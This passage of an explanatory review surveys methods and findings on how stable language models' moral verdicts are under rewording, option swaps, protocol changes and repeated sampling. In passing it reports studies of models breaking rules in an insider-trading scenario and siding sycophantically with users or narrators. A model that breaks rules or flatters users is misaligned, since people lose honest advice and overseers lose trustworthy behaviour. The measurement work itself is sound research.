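The people who check the versions need a rule for rejecting them. Li and colleagues kept a situation only if at least four of five reviewers agreed that the object faced the greater harm, that everyday knowledge was enough to see this, that no unstated condition changed the comparison, and that both actions were natural. Their paraphrases had a weaker check. One model rewrote each prompt, two others judged the rewrite independently, and either could reject it. This left 262 of the 285, of which the researchers read 50. The wording also had to differ substantially from the original, because a paraphrase that barely changes the text makes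 any model look consistent.

Testers often report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two reviewers decided independently, each at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also measure agreement between a model's verdicts on two wordings of the same cases. If a model answers "permissible" to 95% of cases in each wording, and its verdicts on the two wordings are independent, they will match 90.5% of the time, but kappa will be 0.

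Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same rating. Two reviewers checked 100 variants for van Nuenen and Sachdeva and agreed on whether the variant passed overall in 94% of cases, yet kappa was −0.02. One reviewer passed 99 and the other 95, so chance alone would produce 94.1% agreement, and the low kappa is not alarming. On whether a variant contained unintended changes, however, one reviewer flagged 19 and the other 8, and they agreed on 75% of the variants. This means they flagged only one variant in common, so it is hard to be confident that either reviewer caught most of the unintended changes. A tester should publish the counts alongside kappa.

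If a variant changes the meaning despite these checks, several models will usually change their verdicts in the same direction. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts should then reread the pair, because excluding variants for causing changes would bias the result.

### Fixing the protocol

Asking for one of a fixed set of verdicts makes scoring easy but hides how often a model gives no verdict when it is free not to. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the Reddit posts with no instructions, 21.0% of the responses contained no verdict, against 0.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation followed by a label. Scherrer and colleagues told models that refused to answer not to reply that they were language models and couldn't answer moral questions. They excluded invalid answers, and if a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they recorded its likelihood of choosing each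 action as 0.5. A model that always refuses then looks the same as one that chooses at random. It is better to offer "no verdict" as an option and count it as a separate category. Li and colleagues' consistency score leaves out answers without a clear choice, so a model that never made one would score 100%. For this reason, in some of their analyses they also report how often models decide.

Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but researchers have to convert them into verdicts, usually with another model. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's validation sample of 59 responses, two people choosing among five labels agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, while the classifier agreed with one of them 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The classifier labeled 40% of responses "no verdict", compared with 15–19% for the people. It did much better at the simpler task of judging whether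 the response blamed the narrator.

Classification errors look like inconsistency. If a classifier gets 10% of two-way verdicts wrong at random, two identical verdicts will appear to differ 18% of the time. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the name of the tested model from two classifiers, allowing the label "unknown", and sending disagreements to a third model. A person checked 100 randomly chosen final labels and agreed with all of them. But a different model labeled the answers to the paraphrases, which could account for part of any small shift between wordings. The same classifier should label the answers to both wordings and the repeated answers, so that its random errors are included in the noise floor. The noise floor won't account for errors that depend on the wording, so a person needs to check a sample of labels from each version to find them.

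Testers should use the temperature that users will get, because temperature can change which verdict is more common as well as how much the verdicts vary. In the insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Lowering the temperature didn't make the measured rates more repeatable. Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 runs six times and found differences of 3–10 points, both at temperature 0 and at other settings. Testers should also record the date and the exact model version, and run the original and variant wordings of a case in random order. If all the originals run on Monday and all the variants on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night will look like an effect of wording.

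### Swapping the options

A model may choose "A" because of the action it describes, because it comes first, or because of the letter itself. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, separates these possibilities by rearranging the options in three ways. One of its MoralChoice cases concerns a terminally ill mother in constant pain who asks for help to die. The table shows the answers that three simple habits would produce.

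| Version | Options as shown | Always picks the first line | Always picks "A" | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. refuse, B. assist | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Context swap: the actions trade places | A. assist, B. refuse | assist | assist | refuse |
| Option swap: the letters trade places | B. refuse, A. assist | refuse | assist | refuse |
| Full swap: whole lines trade places | B. assist, A. refuse | assist | refuse | refuse |

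A model that always picks the first line scores 100% for consistency under the option swap and 0% under the other two. One that always picks "A" scores 100% under the full swap and 0% under the others. A tester who used only one swap could therefore give either model 0% or 100%, depending on the swap.

Real models showed both patterns on the contested cases. Llama-2-13b, which mostly picked "B", scored 18.7% under the context swap, 10.7% under the option swap and 90.0% under the full swap. Gemma-2b scored 31.9%, 88.2% and 39.6% in the same order, suggesting it preferred a position. Mixtral-8x7B scored between 86% and 88% on all three. Random answers would match half the time, so a score far below 50% suggests bias rather than indecision.

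Zhou and colleagues also combine the three scores into one that is meant to correct for both biases. The size of the correction depends on a weight they set by hand to 0.1, and no correction of this kind can recover a preference that the model didn't express because it was following the letters. The three separate scores are more informative. Zhou and colleagues tested older models, but option order still matters. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed 14.3% of the untrained model's verdicts on contested MoralChoice cases.

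When the order of the options isn't the subject of the test, the simplest remedy is to show each order equally often. Scherrer and colleagues combined two orders with three styles of question (choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, compare the two actions), which gives their six forms. Averaging over the forms removes a preference for a letter from the overall rate, but a model that always picks "A" then comes out at 50%, the same as an undecided model. Telling them apart requires measuring how much the forms disagree.

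### Why one answer per version misleads

Suppose a tester asks about Ana's broken promise 15 times in the original wording and 15 times in a variant. The model answers "permissible" 9 times to the original and 6 times to the variant. This looks like an effect of wording, since the majority verdict has changed.

If these shares, 60% and 40%, are the true rates, there is a $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 48%, chance that two answers to the original will differ, meaning that one is "permissible" and the other isn't. Two answers, one to each wording, will differ with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%. A tester who collected one answer per version would see a change about half the time, but would see one nearly as often by asking the original twice.

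The flip rate is the share of cases on which the verdicts differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i \neq v_i']$$

Here $v_i$ is the verdict on case $i$ in one version, $v_i'$ is the verdict in the other, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When both verdicts come from the same prompt, the formula gives the noise floor. A flip rate means little until one subtracts the noise floor. For Ana's case, that leaves 4 points out of 52.

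Comparing a flip rate with a noise floor only works if both are calculated the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor is the share of cases on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas their flip rate compares one answer to the variant with the most common of three answers to the original. If a model gives the same one of two possible verdicts on a case 90% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a single new answer will differ from the most common of three only about 12% of the time. Their noise floor is therefore too high for this comparison, and some effects of wording could be mistaken for noise.

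A measure that counts prompts where at least one of several answers shows a behavior also depends on the number of runs. Li and colleagues report the share of prompts on which at least one of four answers put the person or animal first. If a model does so in 10% of its answers, the chance of at least one such answer is 34% with four answers and 79% with fifteen.

Comparing the most common verdict for each version doesn't solve the problem, because it misses some large changes and can record a complete reversal on weak evidence, as it would in Ana's case.

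### Measuring the spread of verdicts

Normalized entropy describes how evenly the repeated answers to one prompt are divided:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

$K$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of answers that give verdict $k$, with verdicts that never occur adding nothing. The score is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all $K$ verdicts are equally common. Scores from tests with different numbers of possible verdicts are not comparable, because the score depends heavily on $K$. For example, the 9-to-6 split on Ana's case would score 0.97 if the model had two verdicts to choose from, but 0.42 if it had five, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

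Entropy can also help predict which verdicts will change when a case is reworded. The prediction would be partly circular if the entropy and the baseline verdict came from the same answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by calculating entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counting changes from the verdict in run 1.

Scherrer and colleagues' measures take the different forms of a question into account. They start from the action likelihood, which is the total probability of all the texts that amount to choosing a given action. Since companies often don't reveal these probabilities, the tester estimates the likelihood as the share of sampled answers that choose the action. Scherrer and colleagues took 10 samples per form on contested cases and 5 on clear ones, at temperature 1. With $Z$ as the set of forms and $p_z$ as the action likelihoods under form $z$, the other measures are:

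$$\bar p = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} p_z \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} H(p_z) \qquad \text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} D_{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The marginal action likelihood $\bar p$ is the likelihood of each action averaged over question forms. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, so an even split between two actions scores 1 and an 80–20 split about 0.7. QF-E is the model's average uncertainty within a single form. QF-C, or question-form consistency, is 1 if every form gives the same likelihoods, and falls as they diverge from the average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the sum over actions of $p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$.

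The entropy of the average equals QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). QF-E measures the uncertainty that remains however the tester asks, and 1 − QF-C measures disagreement between forms. Together they distinguish the two models that look the same after averaging. A model that is undecided under every form has a QF-E of 1 and a QF-C of 1. A model that always picks "A" has a QF-E of 0, because it is certain each time, and a QF-C of 0, because the action it chooses changes when the options are swapped.

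To compute the average, testers must decide how much weight to give each question form. Scherrer and colleagues weighted the forms equally and point out that other weights could lead to different conclusions. Ideally the weights would reflect how users phrase their questions, but testers rarely know that.

Small samples distort these measures too. If the two wordings of Ana's case count as two forms, QF-E and QF-C are both 0.971, which leaves a disagreement of 0.029 bits. With 15 answers to each wording, the average disagreement would be about 0.024 bits even if the wording had no effect.

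### Subtracting the noise

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can measure philosophical competence, uses an estimator that removes this distortion. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) derives the estimator in full for a test of whether a model gives in equally often to two kinds of threat.

Let $X$ be 1 when an answer to the original is "permissible" and 0 when it isn't, and let $Y$ be the same for the variant. The true rates are $p$ and $q$, and the aim is to estimate $(p-q)^2$. The obvious method is to square the difference between the sample shares $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$. But for any random quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to $\bar X - \bar Y$, with $n$ independent answers per version, this gives:

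$$E\left[(\bar X - \bar Y)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

The obvious method therefore overestimates the gap by the last term. Even if $p$ and $q$ are equal, the sample shares will usually differ a little, and squaring turns every difference into a positive number. The remedy is to estimate the last term and subtract it:

$$\hat d = (\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}{n}$$

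Here $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances, with $n-1$ in the denominator so that they are correct on average. For yes-or-no verdicts, $s_X^2$ is $\frac{n}{n-1}\bar X(1-\bar X)$.

In Ana's case the squared difference is $(0.6-0.4)^2$, or 0.04. Each sample variance is $\frac{15}{14} \times 0.24$, about 0.257, so the correction is $0.514/15$, or about 0.034. Subtracting it leaves about 0.006, so most of the squared difference is what we would expect from chance.

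Counting pairs of answers gives the same number. Of the 105 possible pairs of answers to the original, 54 (51.4%) disagree, and the variant gives the same figure. This is higher than the earlier 48% because that figure was calculated as if 60% were the exact true rate, while this count allows for 60% being an estimate from 15 answers. Of the 225 pairs with one answer from each wording, 117 (52.0%) disagree, so the difference is again about 0.006. Oesterheld's estimator is thus the flip rate minus the noise floor, calculated from every available pair.

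More samples reduce the correction. The table keeps the shares at 60% and 40% and changes only the number of answers.

| Answers per version | Squared difference | Correction for chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Oesterheld took 20 to 40 samples per wording, with more for the models whose answers varied most. Libert and colleagues took 100 for each version of their dilemmas, which lets them draw some conclusions about individual versions. With 15 answers per wording, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference on Ana's case runs from about −16 to +56 points, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the wording matters.

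The estimate becomes useful when averaged over many cases. With $k$ independent cases, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual estimates divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Some estimates will be negative, even though a squared gap can't be, and the tester has to leave them negative. Replacing them with zero would bias the average upward, because it would reduce errors below the true value but not those above it. Libert and colleagues subtract sampling noise from the variance between paraphrases in a similar way, but they set negative results to zero. A perfectly stable model with middling rates would therefore tend to score slightly below perfect.

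### Allowing for models that always give the same answer

A model that answered "permissible" to everything would have a gap of zero on every pair. This was a practical concern for Oesterheld because some of the prompts he compared contained only examples with very low ratings, which could lead a model to rate everything low. He therefore divided the average gap by the variance of the model's scores across all cases. The result measures how much scores vary between equivalent texts relative to how much they vary between different ones.

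Suppose one model has an average squared gap of 0.006 and a variance across cases of 0.1, while another nearly always says "permissible" and has a gap of 0.0002 and a variance of 0.0005. Judged by the gap alone, the second model looks thirty times as consistent, but dividing each gap by the variance gives scores of 0.06 and 0.4, which make the second model look much less consistent. For a model that never varies, the result is zero divided by zero, so the test can't measure its consistency.

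Oesterheld acknowledges that the division has a flaw. A model can raise its variance by giving extreme scores, which may make it easier to be consistent. The variance also depends on the choice of cases, so scores are comparable only between models that answered the same set. Since the measure compares averages, a model that gave random 50/50 answers to every contested case, in both wordings, and answered the clear ones firmly would get a perfect score. The measure therefore needs to be reported with the noise floor or the normalized entropy.

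## How steady models' moral verdicts are

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the effects of chance, wording and protocol in one study. They collected 2,939 posts submitted to the Reddit forum between January and March 2025, choosing recent ones so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged every version at temperature 0.4, producing 129,156 judgments. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

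### Rewording the story

Three of the rewrites made surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict. The adjusted noise floor is a recalculation explained below.

| Model | Noise floor | Adjusted noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks |
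|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little, because 7.5% lies within the noise floor of 4–13%. But that noise floor, as noted earlier, is too high for this comparison, because it counts every post on which three runs were not unanimous. If the answers to a post divide between two verdicts, and the rarer one has probability $q$, the rate they used and the comparable one are:

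$$P(\text{three runs not unanimous}) = 3q(1-q)$$

$$P(\text{new answer differs from the majority of three}) = q(1-q)\,[1 + 4q(1-q)]$$

The second is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first, which gives the adjusted range in the table. Measured against that range, surface edits affect every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3. They changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while chance alone would have changed at most 2.6%.

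Some of this effect may be legitimate, because not every surface edit was trivial. In a post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, which a reader might well want to know, and the four models' verdicts mostly changed.

The point-of-view result is harder to interpret. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but a rewrite that kept the same first-person narrator and story and removed the forum's slang still changed 21.3%. For example, the second rewrite replaced "AITA" with "Am I at fault" in the question "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?"

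A likely reason is that the instructions changed too. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum, asked whether the narrator was "the asshole", and offered the forum's own labels as answers. For the rewrites, the prompt presented an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so a model could reasonably answer the two questions differently. The 24.3% therefore reflects changes in both the posts' wording and the instructions. The 6-point gap between the third-person and first-person rewrites is probably a better measure of the effect of point of view, though their labels also differed slightly.

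The persuasive remarks changed 10.8% of verdicts. Such a change can be reasonable, since a fair judge may treat a remark like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" as evidence. Reporting that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Insisting on innocence also raised that share, by 1.9 points, so the models did not simply accept the narrator's view.

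Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed. Of those changes, 58% altered whether the narrator was at fault, which amounts to about 7% of all judgments. The rest matter less to the person asking, such as a change from "no one" to "the other person". Among GPT-4.1's changes, 28% altered whether the narrator was at fault, compared with 78% among Qwen's.

### Why no-fault verdicts change most

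Verdicts that no one was at fault changed most often, followed by verdicts that everyone was. Verdicts against the narrator alone changed less often, and verdicts against the other person changed least by far. This ranking is more reliable than the percentages behind it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the flip rate of no-fault verdicts as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. In the set of figures that includes 54.0%, verdicts against the other person changed 8.9% of the time and every other kind changed at least 29.8% of the time. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts were against the other person, these figures imply an overall rate of at least about 18%, not the reported 12.4%.

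The case of the man who questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea shows why these verdicts change so easily. Both had a point, since he had watched caffeine make her ill many times, and she is an adult who can choose her own drinks. When the story included an added sentence in which he declared that he had done nothing wrong, Claude's answer called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek's said he should have respected her autonomy. The original story already supported that criticism, so one new sentence was enough to change the verdict. The four models changed their verdicts on this case 26 times in all, and 24 of those changes were from clearing the man to blaming him.

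A no-fault verdict means that neither party's conduct was bad enough to blame, so a slightly harsher view of either person can change it. Verdicts against the other person are usually harder to change, because people tend to post on the forum when they think someone has wronged them, and one added sentence rarely excuses what that person did.

Chance probably contributes as well. A rare verdict is more likely than a common one to be a chance result, so asking again tends to produce the common one. Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changed verdicts mostly moved to "the other person is at fault", the most common verdict, and they attribute this to its frequency rather than to any bias in the models.

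If close cases are the fragile ones, repeating the original question should help identify them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 200 posts by comparing each post's normalized entropy across repeated runs with how often the rewrites changed its verdict. Their abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, but the body of the paper gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The lower figures are preferable because their calculation keeps the runs used for the entropy separate from the baseline verdict.

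A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between posts, and one of 0.23 for about a twentieth. As entropy across repeated answers rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted chance of a changed verdict roughly doubled, from 15–25% to 35–55%. Resampling is therefore useful for spotting verdicts that may change, but it is a poor substitute for testing variants, especially with a model like GPT-4.1, whose entropy is nearly always close to zero.

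### Changing how the question is put

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models 100 unedited posts and varied only how they asked for a verdict. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict instead of after, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5%.

Models differed widely around these averages. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, even though GPT-4.1 had been steadier when nothing changed. With 100 posts per model, each figure could be off by up to 10 points, which is too little to explain the 28-point gap. A model's verdicts can therefore be very repeatable under one protocol and still depend heavily on the choice of protocol.

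Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than anything else they varied, but the way they chose their 100 posts makes the evidence weaker than it looks. They selected posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were divided equally among the four kinds of blame. As a result, three-quarters of the sample came from the kinds that change more easily, which make up less than half of the full collection. Any edit, or chance alone, would change more verdicts in such a sample, so the 22.8% can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits or with the noise floor.

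The largest change came from giving the model no instructions, as most users do. Verdicts then differed from the original ones 55% of the time. Some of that difference comes from the classifier that turned free text into verdicts, which agreed with human readers only about half the time, and some from answers that contained no verdict. But the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator also fell, from 38.2% to 9.2%, in the wider protocol sample of 1,200 texts, which includes rewritten posts. A user who tells a chatbot about a quarrel without giving instructions is much less likely to hear that it was their fault than a benchmark of the same model would suggest.

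Changing the model had a comparable effect. Any two of the four gave the same verdict on 63–77% of posts.

### Longer conversations with newer models

The four models in the Reddit study date from 2024 and early 2025, and each judged a post in a single reply. Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) in multi-turn conversations. They used 200 dilemmas from the MoReBench benchmark, half about everyday life and half about decisions an AI agent might face.

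In one of the everyday dilemmas, the user needs supplies for a charity event and finds cheap ones that were made in a sweatshop. The user describes the situation, gives one reason for buying them and one against, and asks, "So what do I do?" Tennant and colleagues varied the order of the two reasons and whether they came in one message or two. In some conversations, the user also stated a preference or added a relevant or irrelevant remark. Each of the 200 dilemmas had 60 versions, and testing four models on all of them produced 48,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer on a nine-point scale from −1 (don't do it) to 1 (do it), and its ratings exactly matched those of human readers 86% of the time.

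Reversing the two reasons switched the advice between "do it" and "don't do it" in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages rather than one switched it in 10–24% of cases.

Tennant and colleagues did not repeat any conversation unchanged, so they did not measure how much of this variation is due to chance. They used temperature 0 and, because of cost, only one fixed seed per model, but hosted models can vary even at those settings. Each conversation also contained several long replies, and an early difference can affect everything after it. The rates of 13–22% and 10–24% are therefore best read as upper estimates of the effects of order and length alone.

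The order of the reasons had some effect on verdicts. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models tended to favor the one they had received last, a pattern that chance wouldn't produce. Putting the reason in favor last multiplied the odds of a more favorable rating by about 1.5 to 1.7. When both reasons came in one message, the same reversal multiplied the odds by no more than 1.1, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Because the conversations weren't repeated, it is unclear whether verdicts that changed in that condition did so by chance or because order pushed different cases in opposite directions.

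The difference may arise because a model that receives the reasons separately has to reply to the first before seeing the second. The second reason then acts as an objection to what the model has just written, and models trained to be agreeable may give such objections too much weight.

Irrelevant remarks, such as one about the lovely weather, had practically no effect on the average rating. The largest average difference for any model was 0.027 points on a scale two points long. This rules out a general shift in one direction, but individual verdicts may still have changed. If a remark turned ten answers from "yes" to "no" and ten others from "no" to "yes", the average would stay the same.

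Relevant new facts changed the advice. In the everyday dilemmas, they moved ratings by up to 0.66 points in the expected direction, and Claude's ratings by up to 0.4. In the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's ratings moved only 0.15 points on average when the new fact favored acting.

A model that changes its verdict less isn't clearly worse. In one conversation, a hotel guest has learned that the resort exploits local people and is considering whether to expose it. The guest then says that the Wi-Fi is monitored, guards search everyone who leaves, and the ferry departs in two hours, and asks whether to drop the idea. Claude advised the guest to stay safe, memorize the details and report the resort from home. It also told the guest that each message had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". The new facts were good reasons to delay the report but not to abandon it. A score that rewards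 large changes of mind would penalize this sensible answer. Nearly all the new facts were time limits or physical obstacles of this kind, so we can learn little from the results about how models respond to other sorts of evidence.

### Siding with the user

In some conversations, the user said early on that they thought they should or should not take the action. This moved the final ratings of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale. Claude's ratings did not shift significantly. The average shifts are small, but individual ratings moved by as much as 1.5 points. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how many of those large shifts the user's view caused.

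Moral sycophancy can also mean siding with whoever tells the story, and models do much worse on that measure. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues published in 2025, presents Reddit conflicts from opposing sides. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Affirming both is a contradiction if the model tells each person that the other is to blame, but not if its verdict is that neither did anything wrong.

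None of the eleven rewrites in the Reddit study had the other person tell the story, so its flip rates don't measure this problem. A model could give the same verdict on every rewording of a narrator's story and still reach the opposite verdict when the narrator's partner tells it. The small effects that Tennant and colleagues found don't contradict this, because their users were deciding what to do next and stated an opinion in a single sentence. Someone describing a quarrel chooses which facts to include, which gives a model much more to agree with.

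### Option labels and the Moral Machine

Some published findings about models' moral preferences turned out to depend on how the options were labeled. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but some of their other preferences differed from people's.

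In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and got virtually the same results from 50,000 scenarios. They then renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

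A model that always picks the same label should show no moral preferences, so Oh and Demberg suspected a problem with the data. They found that Takemoto's program had not distributed the options evenly. In scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one, for example, choosing "Case 1" counted as a preference for the larger group 75% of the time. The same imbalance linked "Case 1" to old people, men and people of high status. A model that habitually chose "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor these groups, and the apparent preferences would reverse if it habitually chose the second option.

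Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios without the imbalance. Some small models then showed hardly any preferences. Larger ones, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, still showed several, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported. Llama-3.1-70B was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets, which were the most intuitive of Takemoto's findings.

Even this model was sensitive to the form of the question. Changing the labels to letters changed 19.8% of its choices, and swapping the labels between the two scenarios changed 36.7%. It made the same choice under all 16 forms of the prompt in only 12.6% of cases. That figure is low partly because agreement across all 16 forms is a strict requirement. If each of the 15 alternative forms had a 10% chance of changing the choice, independently of the others, only 21% of cases would meet it. Oh and Demberg also used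 a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how often repeating the original prompt would have changed the choice.

They conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a forced one-word choice between two terrible outcomes measured these models' values badly. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models were highly accurate regardless of the form of the prompt. The experiments do give strong reason to distrust any survey of a model's values that used only one set of labels in one order.

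### How people compare

People change their answers too, and a few studies allow a comparison. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang asked models about more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They also gave the controversial US questions to 165 people. Large models were at least as consistent as the people across paraphrases of one question and across related questions on one topic. For related questions, where 0 is perfect consistency and 0.46 is roughly the worst possible score, the people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Like the people, Llama 3 was inconsistent mainly on topics where opinion is divided. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

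The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people had to choose an answer, whereas for most models Moore and colleagues used the probability of each answer. Suppose a paraphrase lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 55% to 45%. Their measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is only 0.007 for this change. For an equally undecided person who happened to answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, it would be 1, the maximum.

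In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When breaking a moral rule would bring a better outcome, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than the people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

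A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias and another that the people didn't share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", however Cheung and colleagues phrased the question. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether Ana should cancel her visit and when asked whether she should keep it, so its advice depends on the wording. According to PsyPost, both biases also appeared in more naturalistic situations, where the people showed neither.

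A model that always answers "no" gets a perfect consistency score when paraphrases keep the question's meaning, but fails completely when the question is reversed. A test should therefore include both "Should she do it?" and "Should she refrain?", just as a multiple-choice test should present the options in both orders.

Psychologists have also measured how often people change their answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer roughly 10–18% of the time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and some ratings changed.

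GPT-4.1's verdicts look steadier than the kidney decisions, since its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of Reddit posts. But many of those posts were easy to judge, and the kidney choices were selected for being hard. GPT-4o's answers to the repeated trolley question were far less steady than the kidney decisions. The causes also differ, because a person who answers differently a week later may have thought about the question in the meantime, which a model in a fresh session has not done.

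Irrelevant features of presentation can affect even experts' moral judgments. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced other people's. In 2015, they reported that the effect persisted when they encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering. These experiments changed the order of whole cases, so one judgment could influence the next, whereas Tennant and colleagues changed the order of two reasons within a case. The experiments show that people are sensitive to order too, but not whether they are more or less sensitive than models.

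### Why the studies seem to disagree

Moore and colleagues call large models relatively consistent, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the word "fragility" in their title. They disagree mostly because they tested different things and scored them differently.

| Study | What changed | What counted as a difference | Allowance for chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Wording of a short question | Distance between answer probabilities | Probabilities mostly avoid sampling noise | Large models at least as consistent as people |
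| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Surface details of a story | A different verdict out of five | Three runs of the original | 7.5% of verdicts |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Explanation before verdict | A different verdict out of five | Three runs, on a different mix of posts | 22.8% of verdicts |
| Tennant and colleagues | Order of two reasons | Advice switches between for and against | None | 13–22% of cases |
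| Oh and Demberg | "Case 1/2" to "(A)/(B)", Llama-3.1-70B | The other option | None | 19.8% of choices |

The studies largely agree that models' moral verdicts are fairly stable when a question is reworded and much less stable when its format changes. Paraphrasing a one-line question about euthanasia changes the verdicts very little, and surface edits to a story have a similarly small effect. The high rates of changed verdicts come from altering the labels, the instructions or the structure of the conversation.

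The choice of cases affects consistency about as much. Tennant and colleagues used only dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, whereas more than half of the Reddit verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were hard to shift. Moore and colleagues found that most models were considerably more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, though the difference was small for GPT-4o.

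Model size may matter too. Of the models that Oh and Demberg ran through all 16 prompts, the largest kept the same choice most often and Llama-2-7B never did. Moore and colleagues did not study the effect of size, but they suggest that larger models may have less of the inconsistency found earlier in small ones. It is harder to tell whether newer models are steadier. The inconsistency rates for the early-2026 models in Tennant and colleagues' study are no lower than many of the older ones, but that study used harder dilemmas and longer conversations, and it did not measure noise. Showing that newer models are steadier would require running old and new models repeatedly on the same cases with the same protocol.

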